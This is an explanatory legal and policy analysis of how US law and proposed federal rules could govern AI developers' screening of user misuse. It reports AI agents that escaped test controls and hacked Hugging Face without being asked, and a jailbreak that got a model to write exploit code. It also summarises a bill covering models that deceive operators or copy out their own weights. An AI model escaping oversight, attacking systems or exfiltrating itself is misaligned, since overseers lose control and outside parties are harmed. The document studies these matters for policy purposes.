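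Deception law is much weaker against a developer that says nothing. An omission can be deceptive if it makes another statement misleading, for example if a company advertises human review without mentioning that its reviewers read only English. But in 1984 the FTC decided that pure silence by the manufacturer International Harvester was unfair but not deceptive. The company had failed to warn farmers that hot fuel could spurt from its tractors.

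A developer can therefore reduce its risk by promising less. Frontier safety laws partly prevent this by requiring frameworks, since a false statement in a framework may also deceive customers. Consumer-protection law could also cover false claims about police referrals, which the RAISE Act mostly leaves out.

Consumer-protection law could also protect users from excessive screening. If a developer promised to share chats with the police only in an emergency, and then sent them the novelist's chats when there was no emergency, the FTC could treat the broken promise as deceptive.

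### Harm to people who aren't customers

Under the FTC Act, a practice can be unfair even if the company never made a false statement. The practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid, and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh that injury.

The people most at risk from weak misuse screening are strangers whom a user attacks or defrauds. They can't avoid a chatbot that somebody else is using, so the second part of the test is easy to meet. It is less obvious that they count as "consumers" of the chatbot, or that the developer caused their injuries when a user chose to commit the crime.

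*FTC v. Neovi*, a 2010 Ninth Circuit decision, helps the FTC on both points. Neovi ran a website where users could create checks without properly proving they controlled the bank account. Fraudsters used it to draw checks on strangers' accounts. The court held Neovi responsible, even though its users had committed the fraud and many of the victims had never dealt with the company.

An AI developer would reply that its product is very different from Neovi's. Users had drawn more than $400 million in checks on accounts that Neovi later froze for fraud, whereas dangerous requests are a tiny share of what people ask a chatbot. A general chatbot also has much larger benefits, which a court would have to weigh. The court might count privacy among these benefits, since stricter screening exposes more harmless conversations to reviewers.

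The table shows how the two tests might apply to several kinds of conduct.

| What the developer does | Deceptive? | Unfair? |
|---|---|---|
| Advertises that staff review every violence flag, but they review one in ten | Probably | Possibly, if serious harm is likely |
| Says nothing about screening and does almost none | Probably not | Possibly |
| Screens as advertised but misses one attacker | No | Probably not |
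| Promises to share chats only in emergencies, then reports the novelist without one | Probably | Uncertain, because her injury may be mostly distress |

The FTC would also have trouble writing an order against unfair screening. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out the FTC's order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to run a reasonable data-security program, because it didn't specify what LabMD had to do. An order to run "reasonable misuse screening" would have the same defect.

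### California's case against OpenAI

Bonta's lawsuit followed the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. No user had asked them to, so the lawsuit concerns a model's own conduct rather than misuse screening. But the state could use the same legal theories against a developer that screened its users badly.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, the first under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. He also says OpenAI has admitted losing control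 of agents at least 80 times during testing.

The word "unlawful" lets the state base a claim on a violation of another statute. Bonta could in principle have used SB 53, California's frontier safety law, but IBTimes UK's account of the claims doesn't mention it. If he did leave it out, one likely reason is that SB 53's reporting rules fit this incident poorly, because it happened during a test and apparently injured nobody.

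The second claim is public nuisance, an old doctrine about conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people, such as polluting a river. Bonta argues that OpenAI interfered with Californians' use of their property by disrupting local organizations and services (Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*). A court weighs the harm against the social value of the conduct, and the state says that unsafe testing has too little value to justify the risk. The state also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI's own warnings may help the state show this, since Bonta notes that the company had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

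Courts disagree about how far public nuisance law applies to businesses. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in homes because they had promoted it for indoor use knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply the doctrine to Johnson & Johnson's marketing of opioids.

California is suing the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. It wants an injunction, the return of money or property that OpenAI acquired unfairly, and disgorgement, which would make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

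The total penalty depends on what a court counts as a violation. If it counts 80 incidents, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them. If it counts one violation for each of a million Californians who saw a misleading statement, they would owe $5 billion. High counts are possible when a company repeats a false claim to many people. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each misleading communication.

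OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit singles out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports since the incident and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Evidence about other labs may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it wouldn't excuse a false statement about those precautions. No court has ruled on the claims.

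### Applying California's theory to misuse screening

Bonta has already suggested that developers are responsible for customers' misuse. He said in a press release that developers must ensure their models don't "perpetrate or enable cyberattacks" in testing or after release (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). "Enable" would naturally cover a criminal using a released model to hack a hospital.

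The deception claim would need the least change. The state would have to find a false promise about classifiers, bans or human review, instead of one about constant oversight during tests. For an unfairness claim, the state would probably need evidence of a pattern, such as reviewers routinely dismissing flags without reading the conversations.

Public nuisance is harder to apply to misuse than to an agent that misbehaves by itself, because a criminal user stands between the developer and the harm. A released chatbot also has far more social value than an unsafe test. The lead-paint decision required more than a failure to warn, so one missed attacker probably wouldn't be enough. The state would have a better case if a developer promoted a hacking tool to the public after learning that criminals regularly used it.

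An injunction could change how a developer screens for misuse. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says a judge could order OpenAI to improve its monitoring of agents and add other safeguards. Ho also expects discovery to produce a fuller account of what happened, although a settlement before trial could leave much of it private.

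The state had trouble getting that account through its own investigation. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted communications, according to The Vanguard USA. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed his office several times. An attorney general investigating flags that a company dismissed could face the same dispute, with no examiners inside the company to check its answers.

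### Other lawsuits against chatbot makers

Several other cases are closer to misuse screening because they involve what users did. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026. His office called it the first such lawsuit by a state (Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026)). He accuses them of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings while marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children. The suit has ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

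In October a bipartisan group of eight states filed suits against OpenAI in courts across the country. They allege that ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to hurt themselves or others, gave dangerous medical advice, and encouraged paranoia. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. These suits mostly challenge the chatbot's answers. If the states win, OpenAI might have to interrupt dangerous conversations more often, but it wouldn't necessarily have to refer more users to the police.

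A private lawsuit bears more directly on what a developer owes people its users threaten. A stalking victim, suing as Jane Doe, says she reported her stalker's account to OpenAI, which called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but didn't restrict him. Police later arrested him, and he faced four felony counts involving bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that Doe is suing under the Unfair Competition Law and for negligence and product defects.

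Since 2004, a private plaintiff has been able to sue under that law only if the unfair practice cost them money or property. Fear of a stalker isn't enough by itself, though the cost of moving house or hiring security might be. The attorney general doesn't need to show such a loss, so the state can act for victims who lost neither.

Nonprofits are using California law as well. Atkins's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (2026) reports that one public-interest group sued OpenAI on September 29 over the Hugging Face attack. On November 12, Public Citizen and others sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX. Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* (2026) reports that these plaintiffs want to halt further AI development because they say the companies can't adequately control what they build. This suit also relies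 on California's law against unfair business practices, according to Claims Journal. A judge who doubted the companies' safeguards could order much narrower changes than a halt, such as better monitoring.

### The Rytr order and its reversal

The FTC has already tried to hold an AI company responsible for what users might do with its tool. In September 2024 it brought a case against Rytr, a small company that sold an AI writing assistant. One feature wrote customer reviews from a few words of input, adding specific details the user hadn't supplied. The FTC alleged that some subscribers had generated thousands of reviews, which could mislead shoppers if anyone posted them.

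The commissioners voted 3–2 to bring the case, with Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, voting against it. In December they approved an order that banned Rytr from selling any service dedicated to writing reviews, instead of requiring it to screen its users.

In December 2025, under Ferguson, the FTC canceled the order, saying that the original complaint had not shown a violation of the law and that the order burdened AI innovation. Describing his general approach in August 2026, the chairman said the previous administration had targeted AI products because they had a "potentially illegal" use, whereas his FTC looks for false claims, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026).

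Ferguson's objection has some force. Almost any general AI model can write a fake review, so a rule against tools with potentially illegal uses could cover all of them. But the FTC could reject that rule and still act against a company that knows its users are committing fraud and does nothing, as it did in *Neovi*. Under the current approach, the FTC seems more likely to sue a developer for exaggerating its safeguards than for having weak ones.

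### Orders and subpoenas from the FTC

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their chatbots affect children and teenagers. The FTC said it asked how the companies monitor harm before and after release, enforce their own rules, and use or share personal information from conversations.

Detailed answers would reveal more about screening than most companies publish. But the FTC requested them under a power meant for broad studies with no specific enforcement purpose. Anthropic wasn't on the list, and the questions focused on young users rather than the people a user might attack. Such studies can also be slow. The FTC began one on social media and video companies in December 2020 and didn't publish its report until September 2024.

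The agency has since opened an investigation that could lead to a lawsuit. In October 2026 it sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Its lawyers could use these documents to compare what the companies promised with what they did. The inquiry followed incidents involving the models' own conduct, so it may never cover the review of flagged users. FTC investigations can also end without formal action, as Asianet Newsable's *AI Labs In Focus* notes.

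### Whether a refusal could be deceptive

The FTC's newest theory, which concerns chatbots' answers, appears in the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* that it proposed in July 2026. The FTC reasons that AI companies have told customers, directly or by implication, that their systems try to give the best possible answer, so a company probably deceives users if it deliberately steers its system toward another goal without telling them.

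The FTC's main example of deceptive steering is a developer that trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct "historical injustices". Factual errors that result from the technology's limits don't count as steering. The agency also says a company can avoid liability by disclosing its other goals clearly and repeatedly, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026).

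The theory, read literally, could apply to misuse screening, because a safety filter deliberately withholds an answer the user wanted. But according to ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), the proposal exempts cybersecurity measures and limits on speech that the First Amendment doesn't protect. A developer could still stop its model from writing malware. Refusing the novelist's questions probably wouldn't qualify for either exemption, because people can lawfully discuss how guards change shifts.

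Even so, an open refusal is unlikely to be deceptive. The novelist can see that the chatbot won't answer, and most people probably expect it to refuse some dangerous requests.

A hidden intervention is riskier. Suppose a developer added instructions mid-conversation, as Anthropic can, to make its chatbot answer the novelist vaguely while presenting the answer as its best. The developer might have a good reason to hide this, since an open refusal can help an attacker work out which wording to try next. But under the FTC's proposal, it might have to warn users prominently that the chatbot sometimes weakens its answers. Arnold & Porter notes that a disclosure buried in the terms of service may not be enough, and that the proposal is unclear about how specific the warning must be.

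In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), those two advocacy groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They argue that developers make expressive choices when they train a model, and that the First Amendment prevents the government from deciding which answers are accurate enough. They compare the proposal to requiring newspapers to change their editorial practices or carry a disclaimer because they had promised to report the truth.

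The FTC would probably reply that it is regulating misleading commercial claims, which have no First Amendment protection. That reply is strongest when a company makes a specific claim about its product, and weaker when the FTC infers a promise of the "best" answer from general advertising and then judges the model's answers against it. ZwillGen points out that three leading chatbots gave different lists when asked for the most influential Americans of the twentieth century, and none of the lists was wrong.

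The advocacy groups accept that the FTC can police what AI companies say about security and marketing. ZwillGen similarly recommends asking what a company claims about its system and whether it has evidence for those claims. This approach would suit misuse screening. If a developer advertised that its classifiers stop 99 percent of requests for help with biological weapons, the FTC could ask for the test results without deciding which requests the model should refuse.

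### The claim to override state law

The FTC also argues that its authority overrides some state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the agency to explain when federal law displaces state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". The FTC (2026) cites Colorado's AI law as its example, saying it appears to coerce companies into altering their models' answers. The agency reasons that a state can't require a company to deceive its customers, because federal law forbids the deception.

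The advocacy groups reply that the FTC hasn't identified any state law that requires deception. Colorado's law, which takes effect in January 2027, covers systems that influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. Developers must provide documentation, and companies that use the systems must notify the people affected. Companies can meet these requirements without deceiving their customers.

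They also argue that a policy statement can't override state law because it isn't legally binding. They cite the Federal Communications Commission's attempt to enforce its internet policy statement against Comcast, which a federal appeals court rejected in 2010.

The theory shouldn't affect most laws on misuse screening. The RAISE Act, for example, requires frameworks and incident reports, which don't change a chatbot's answers. The theory would be more likely to affect a state law that required chatbots to refuse questions about attacks, but a developer could comply with both laws by disclosing the refusals. It is even less likely to affect Bonta's deception claim, since he is accusing OpenAI of misleading the public.

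The FTC's commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments, and the comment period closed on July 31. Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) lists the agency's processing of those comments as the last step. The FTC could bring a similar case under existing law, but it would have to persuade a court that the company had misled its customers.

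### Penalties, expertise and political control

California sued less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, sooner than any of the new regulators could have been created and staffed. But the suit could still take years. The first California suit against the lead-paint companies began in 2000, and the case ended in a $305 million settlement in 2019.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair practice. It must first obtain an order, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of breaking an order from 2012. A developer caught exaggerating its misuse screening for the first time might therefore pay nothing, though it could face large penalties if it made another false claim in violation of an order.

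Neither enforcer specializes in AI misuse. Bonta announced plans in 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). The FTC has long experience with data security, where it also judges a company's defenses against criminals. That experience should help it examine a developer's systems, but not decide whether the developer should have reported a particular user's violent fantasy to the police.

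The FTC is also vulnerable to political change. Congress gave it five seats and limited each party to three, so that members of both parties would normally take part in its decisions. President Trump removed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and by October 2026 it had only two members voting, according to National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* (2026). The FTC's order against Rytr lasted about a year before new leadership canceled it. A developer deciding whether to invest in better screening can't be confident that the FTC's current view will last beyond the next election.

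The advocacy groups fear that the FTC will also favor some companies. They point out that it took no action after xAI's changes to Grok produced extreme political answers, while Trump attacked Anthropic as "woke". An investigation is costly even if it never reaches court, so a developer might change its safety policies just to avoid one.

State attorneys general have political motives too, and most are elected. But a developer faces many of them at once, from both parties, and a change of leadership in one state doesn't end the others' cases. Fifteen other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face incident, according to Myrow. If several of them sue over screening, they could impose conflicting requirements or negotiate a joint settlement with one set of rules.

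## Export controls and proposals for a federal AI authority

No US federal agency has the statutory job of supervising how AI developers screen their users. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law, which governs what American companies may send or disclose to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw two models in a single evening. No state regulator or attorney general could have acted that fast. The department lifted the controls 18 days later, after Anthropic strengthened one of its safeguards against misuse. The episode has added to calls for a federal authority with published rules.

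### From voluntary testing to a shutdown

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary testing framework. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government would help choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were powerful enough to qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities.

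The order mostly addresses what models can do. It also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but it doesn't ask developers to look for those people.

A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against cyberattacks and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations for defensive work.

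At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before any foreign national could use either model, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It couldn't check its users' nationalities in that time, so it turned off both models for everyone.

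Anthropic's existing identity checks would not have solved the problem, because most users had never shown ID and a driver's license doesn't usually prove citizenship. To prepare for another such order, a developer would have to collect every user's nationality, which is more than most proposals for bank-style checks would require.

On June 26 Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI announced that at the government's request it would at first release its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on Anthropic on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch by July 8, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

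### How an export-control order works

Companies usually learn from public regulations which exports need a license. But the Commerce Department can also privately notify a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular kind of transaction now needs a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to specific buyers in China. Commerce doesn't have to hold a hearing or ask for public comments before sending one.

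Lutnick gave two legal grounds for the Anthropic letter, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other was a regulation on exports that could help foreign military intelligence. That regulation covers only certain countries, including China and Russia, while the letter covered foreign nationals from everywhere. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick also didn't explain which military-intelligence uses he had in mind.

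Using a chatbot probably does not count as an export at all. The regulations can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the company "releases" the technology, which normally means revealing something like source code. A Fable 5 user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's code or weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised that remote access to cloud software was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. Mayer Brown adds that Congress is considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if Commerce already had it.

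Commerce could reply that access to a model lets foreigners copy its abilities. In distillation, a rival trains its own model on another model's answers to an enormous number of questions. Anthropic has itself complained of Chinese companies doing this. Harvard Law Review finds the argument weak, because the export rules don't treat every route to a technology as a release of it. For example, showing a finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not an export under those rules, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the program.

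A company has a limited chance of getting a court to review such an order. The 2018 law exempts export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people usually use to challenge federal agencies' decisions. A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion, a litigation software startup with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the order went beyond the law. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with nothing to decide. A company could therefore lose weeks of business under such an order without a judge ever ruling on whether the order was legal.

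### Whether misuse safeguards were the concern

Nearly all the evidence other than Lutnick's letter suggests that a failure of misuse safeguards was the reason. Lutnick didn't cite such a failure, and according to Gizmodo, his letter didn't mention cybersecurity.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. According to Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that an unnamed White House official described the controls to Politico as "a last resort", used only after officials had spent hours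 pleading with Anthropic to cooperate.

Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. It found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. The government then lifted the controls.

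The new classifier also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic had already set its classifiers to block many probably benign requests, to leave a margin for error, and had made that margin unusually wide for Fable 5. When the system blocks a request, it notifies the user and a less capable model answers instead. A programmer fixing her own code may therefore get worse help, and has no regulator to complain to. Developers that fear a sudden shutdown have a strong reason to accept such mistakes, much as banks report doubtful cases to avoid penalties for missing a real criminal.

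One reason the dispute was hard to resolve is that there is no agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score four things:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what people can do with existing tools
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone else could find it

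By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first point. A government could use a similar scale to decide when to act, but it would want to do the scoring itself because a developer has an interest in a low score.

The settlement may matter more to misuse screening than the shutdown did. According to the Atlantic Council, Lutnick wrote in his letter lifting the controls that Anthropic had agreed to report malicious activity and to proactively detect security risks. Anthropic has publicly promised to notify the government when it identifies significant jailbreaks or "misuse patterns". This commitment is broader than any duty that federal statutes impose on AI developers, apart from the duty to report child sexual abuse material.

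The public doesn't know what the reports will contain. A report can describe a pattern of misuse without naming anyone, but a report of malicious activity might include a user's identity and conversations. Congress would normally decide who may read such reports, how long they may keep them and what protection an innocent user gets, but here the company and the department settled the matter privately.

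The arrangement could also complicate criminal cases. In *Rosenow*, the court allowed providers' reports as evidence partly because the providers had been free not to search. A defendant could argue that Anthropic was less free, because it agreed to detect threats while the government was keeping its best models off the market. The government would answer that Anthropic already screened its users for its own reasons, which is true and might be enough to defeat the argument.

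### Licensing in practice

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress article that the government's steps together now amount to a licensing system for frontier models. The government tests models before release, helps decide who gets them first, and has shown that it can remove a model from the market. He thinks OpenAI could hardly have ignored what had happened to Anthropic two weeks before OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to make the models generally available.

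People with quite different politics have concluded that the executive order amounts to licensing. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes the result as the worst version of licensing, because the government acted after release and without an agreed threshold for danger.

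The government says testing is voluntary. The executive order expressly doesn't authorize a mandatory system of "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models. A Just Security analysis of the order adds that the administration couldn't lawfully have created such a system without statutory authority. Officials can also point out that the controls on Anthropic were brief and that OpenAI publicly described its limited release as a short-term step.

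The disclaimer accurately describes the order, but it doesn't address Conner's argument about what happens to a company that declines a request. Voluntary testing didn't protect Anthropic either. The company had worked with the US government and others to test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) reports that the officials who received the jailbreak report had not been involved in those evaluations.

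The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it, whereas an ordinary license comes with published criteria, a named decision-maker and some way to appeal. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the framework deals with misuse screening, or whether a developer that neglected screening would face any consequence.

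Secrecy also makes favoritism hard to rule out, because competitors and voters cannot check the government's reasons. When the June order was issued, Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over the company's designation as a supply-chain risk. Sexton says that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had capabilities similar to Fable 5's, yet the government treated it very differently. Conner imagines an administration giving one political party's national committee early access to a powerful model and denying it to the other. Nothing shows that politics motivated the June order, and Conner accepts that another administration might have done the same.

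### Which agency, with what power

Sexton, who works at the think tank Third Way, wants Congress to replace these improvised decisions with a mandatory review that a model must pass before it can go on sale. He considers two possible reviewers. One is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that already runs voluntary tests of AI models. The other is a group of private auditors that the government would license and AI developers would pay.

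CAISI could more easily use classified information and work closely with the export-control staff in the same department, but placing the decision there would expose it to White House pressure. Private auditors would be further from politicians, but Sexton warns that they could become rubber stamps for the companies that pay them.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would use private auditors but not require approval before release. A summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) describes a new under secretary of commerce for AI security who would write the rules, receive incident reports and license the auditors. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, as in New York. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend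 or restrict the model. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), developers' safeguards would be acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That test would give the under secretary a lot of discretion and has little bearing on ordinary crimes.

Senators have proposed giving the work to other bodies. U.S. Senate bill S. 2938 would put an evaluation program in the Energy Department, which has long experience with nuclear weapons. Developers that didn't comply couldn't deploy an advanced system, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. A draft bill from Mark Warner's office (U.S. Senate, 2026) would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board. The draft defines a frontier model by whether it is, or could be modified to be, very good at tasks that seriously threaten security, public health or safety, rather than by the computing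 power used to train it.

ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, wants an independent agency. Independence could make a repeat of the June order less likely, because the president would have less direct control over the decision. But the FTC was also designed to be independent, and President Trump still removed its Democratic members.

The table compares four of the proposals. The House's AI Incident Reporting Act, in the last row, comes closest to requiring reports about misuse.

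| Proposal | Agency | Strongest power | Who or what it covers | Likely effect on misuse screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexton's mandatory review | CAISI, or private auditors under government license | Block a model before release | Frontier models, by training volume and capability | Reviewers test safeguards before release and keep checking afterward |
| FRONTIER Act | New under secretary in the Commerce Department | Suspend or restrict a model | Frontier developers, by computing power, revenue and spending | Screening for catastrophic misuse may appear in a published framework |
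| S. 2938 | Energy Department | Ban deployment by developers that don't comply | Advanced AI systems | Evaluators may find that safeguards are weak |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Commerce Department | Demand records and impose fines | Models and developers that the department designates | Some near misses become reportable |

Most of these proposals focus on a model's release. A test before release can show that classifiers stop known jailbreaks, but not whether, six months later, the company's staff will read a flagged conversation properly or call the police about the person who wrote it. Sexton wants evaluations to continue after release, but his central question is whether a model is safe to put on the market.

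### What the House bill would make developers report

Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on June 25. It is now with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). The Commerce Department would have 180 days after the bill became law to decide which models and developers it covered. Those developers would then have seven days to report any listed event, or less if there was an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

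The bill's text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), lists these events:

- a model tries to escape human control, deceive its operators or get around safeguards
- someone steals or credibly tries to steal a model's weights, or the model tries to copy them out itself
- a model has capabilities that could seriously help with cyberattacks, or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
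- a model can greatly speed up AI research in ways that could threaten national security or public safety
- one of these incidents or harms nearly happened, and something other than the developer's safeguards prevented it

The bill's list does not include misuse by users, so the bill would not have required OpenAI to tell anyone about the Tumbler Ridge shooter. The first item applies only when the model itself gets around safeguards, so a jailbreak like Amazon's wouldn't qualify unless it revealed a dangerous capability.

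The near-miss rule comes closest to covering users. Suppose a man tricks a chatbot into giving him real help with a pathogen, then fails because he can't work safely in a laboratory. The developer would probably have to report this, because only the man's lack of skill prevented a disaster. If a classifier had stopped him at the first question, the rule would not apply. The government would therefore hear mostly about attempts that screening failed to stop.

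The bill lets Commerce add other events by regulation if they relate to serious harm to national security or public safety. The department could use this power to require reports of repeated attempts to get help with weapons. It would have a weaker case for including ordinary threats of violence, though a planned attack on a school is arguably a serious harm to public safety.

A report must include any known or suspected "threat actor" and any failure of a safeguard. Commerce could pass this information to police and intelligence agencies. The bill gives the suspected person no right to learn about the report or correct it. If the department used its power to add suspicious conversations to these reports, the novelist could end up in a federal file without knowing it.

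Developers would get much more protection. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and governments couldn't use it to regulate the company, except to enforce the reporting law itself or deal with a danger. Victims could still sue with evidence from elsewhere. These limits should make companies more candid, but they would also prevent Commerce from using a series of worrying reports to require better screening.

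The enforcement powers are fairly strong. Commerce could demand records, question people under oath and order a company to correct its reports. An investigator might therefore be able to inspect dismissed flags to find out whether the company had concealed a near miss. Commerce could also impose a penalty of up to $2 million for each violation, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately.

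### Regulating the company instead of the model

Misuse screening depends on a company's practices as well as its model's capabilities. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, share a model but differ in their safeguards and customers. If Anthropic dismissed half its reviewers, the risk from misuse could rise even if the model stayed the same.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that frontier AI law should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. Ball later joined the White House's science and technology office. As an example, the paper suggests covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general AI models. It estimates that five to ten firms in the United States produce frontier systems.

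Ball and Ramakrishnan's main objection to model-based rules is that the computing power used in training is a poor measure of danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by spending longer on each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, but its training almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's vetoed SB 1047. New York's law uses the same threshold. Regulators could update it, but they would first have to settle difficult questions, such as whether to count failed training runs or the computing power used to make artificial training data.

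If a law applied to models with dangerous capabilities, a developer could avoid regulation by not looking for those capabilities. The duty to warn creates a similar problem if it depends on what the company actually knows. Annual spending is easier to measure and doesn't depend on what the company knows about its models.

Rules about how AI is used have different drawbacks. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments from businesses that used AI in important decisions, such as hiring. It was worded so broadly that a small company might have needed an assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm would decide who saw the advertisement. A law like this places duties on the employer, who can do little to fix a flaw in the underlying model.

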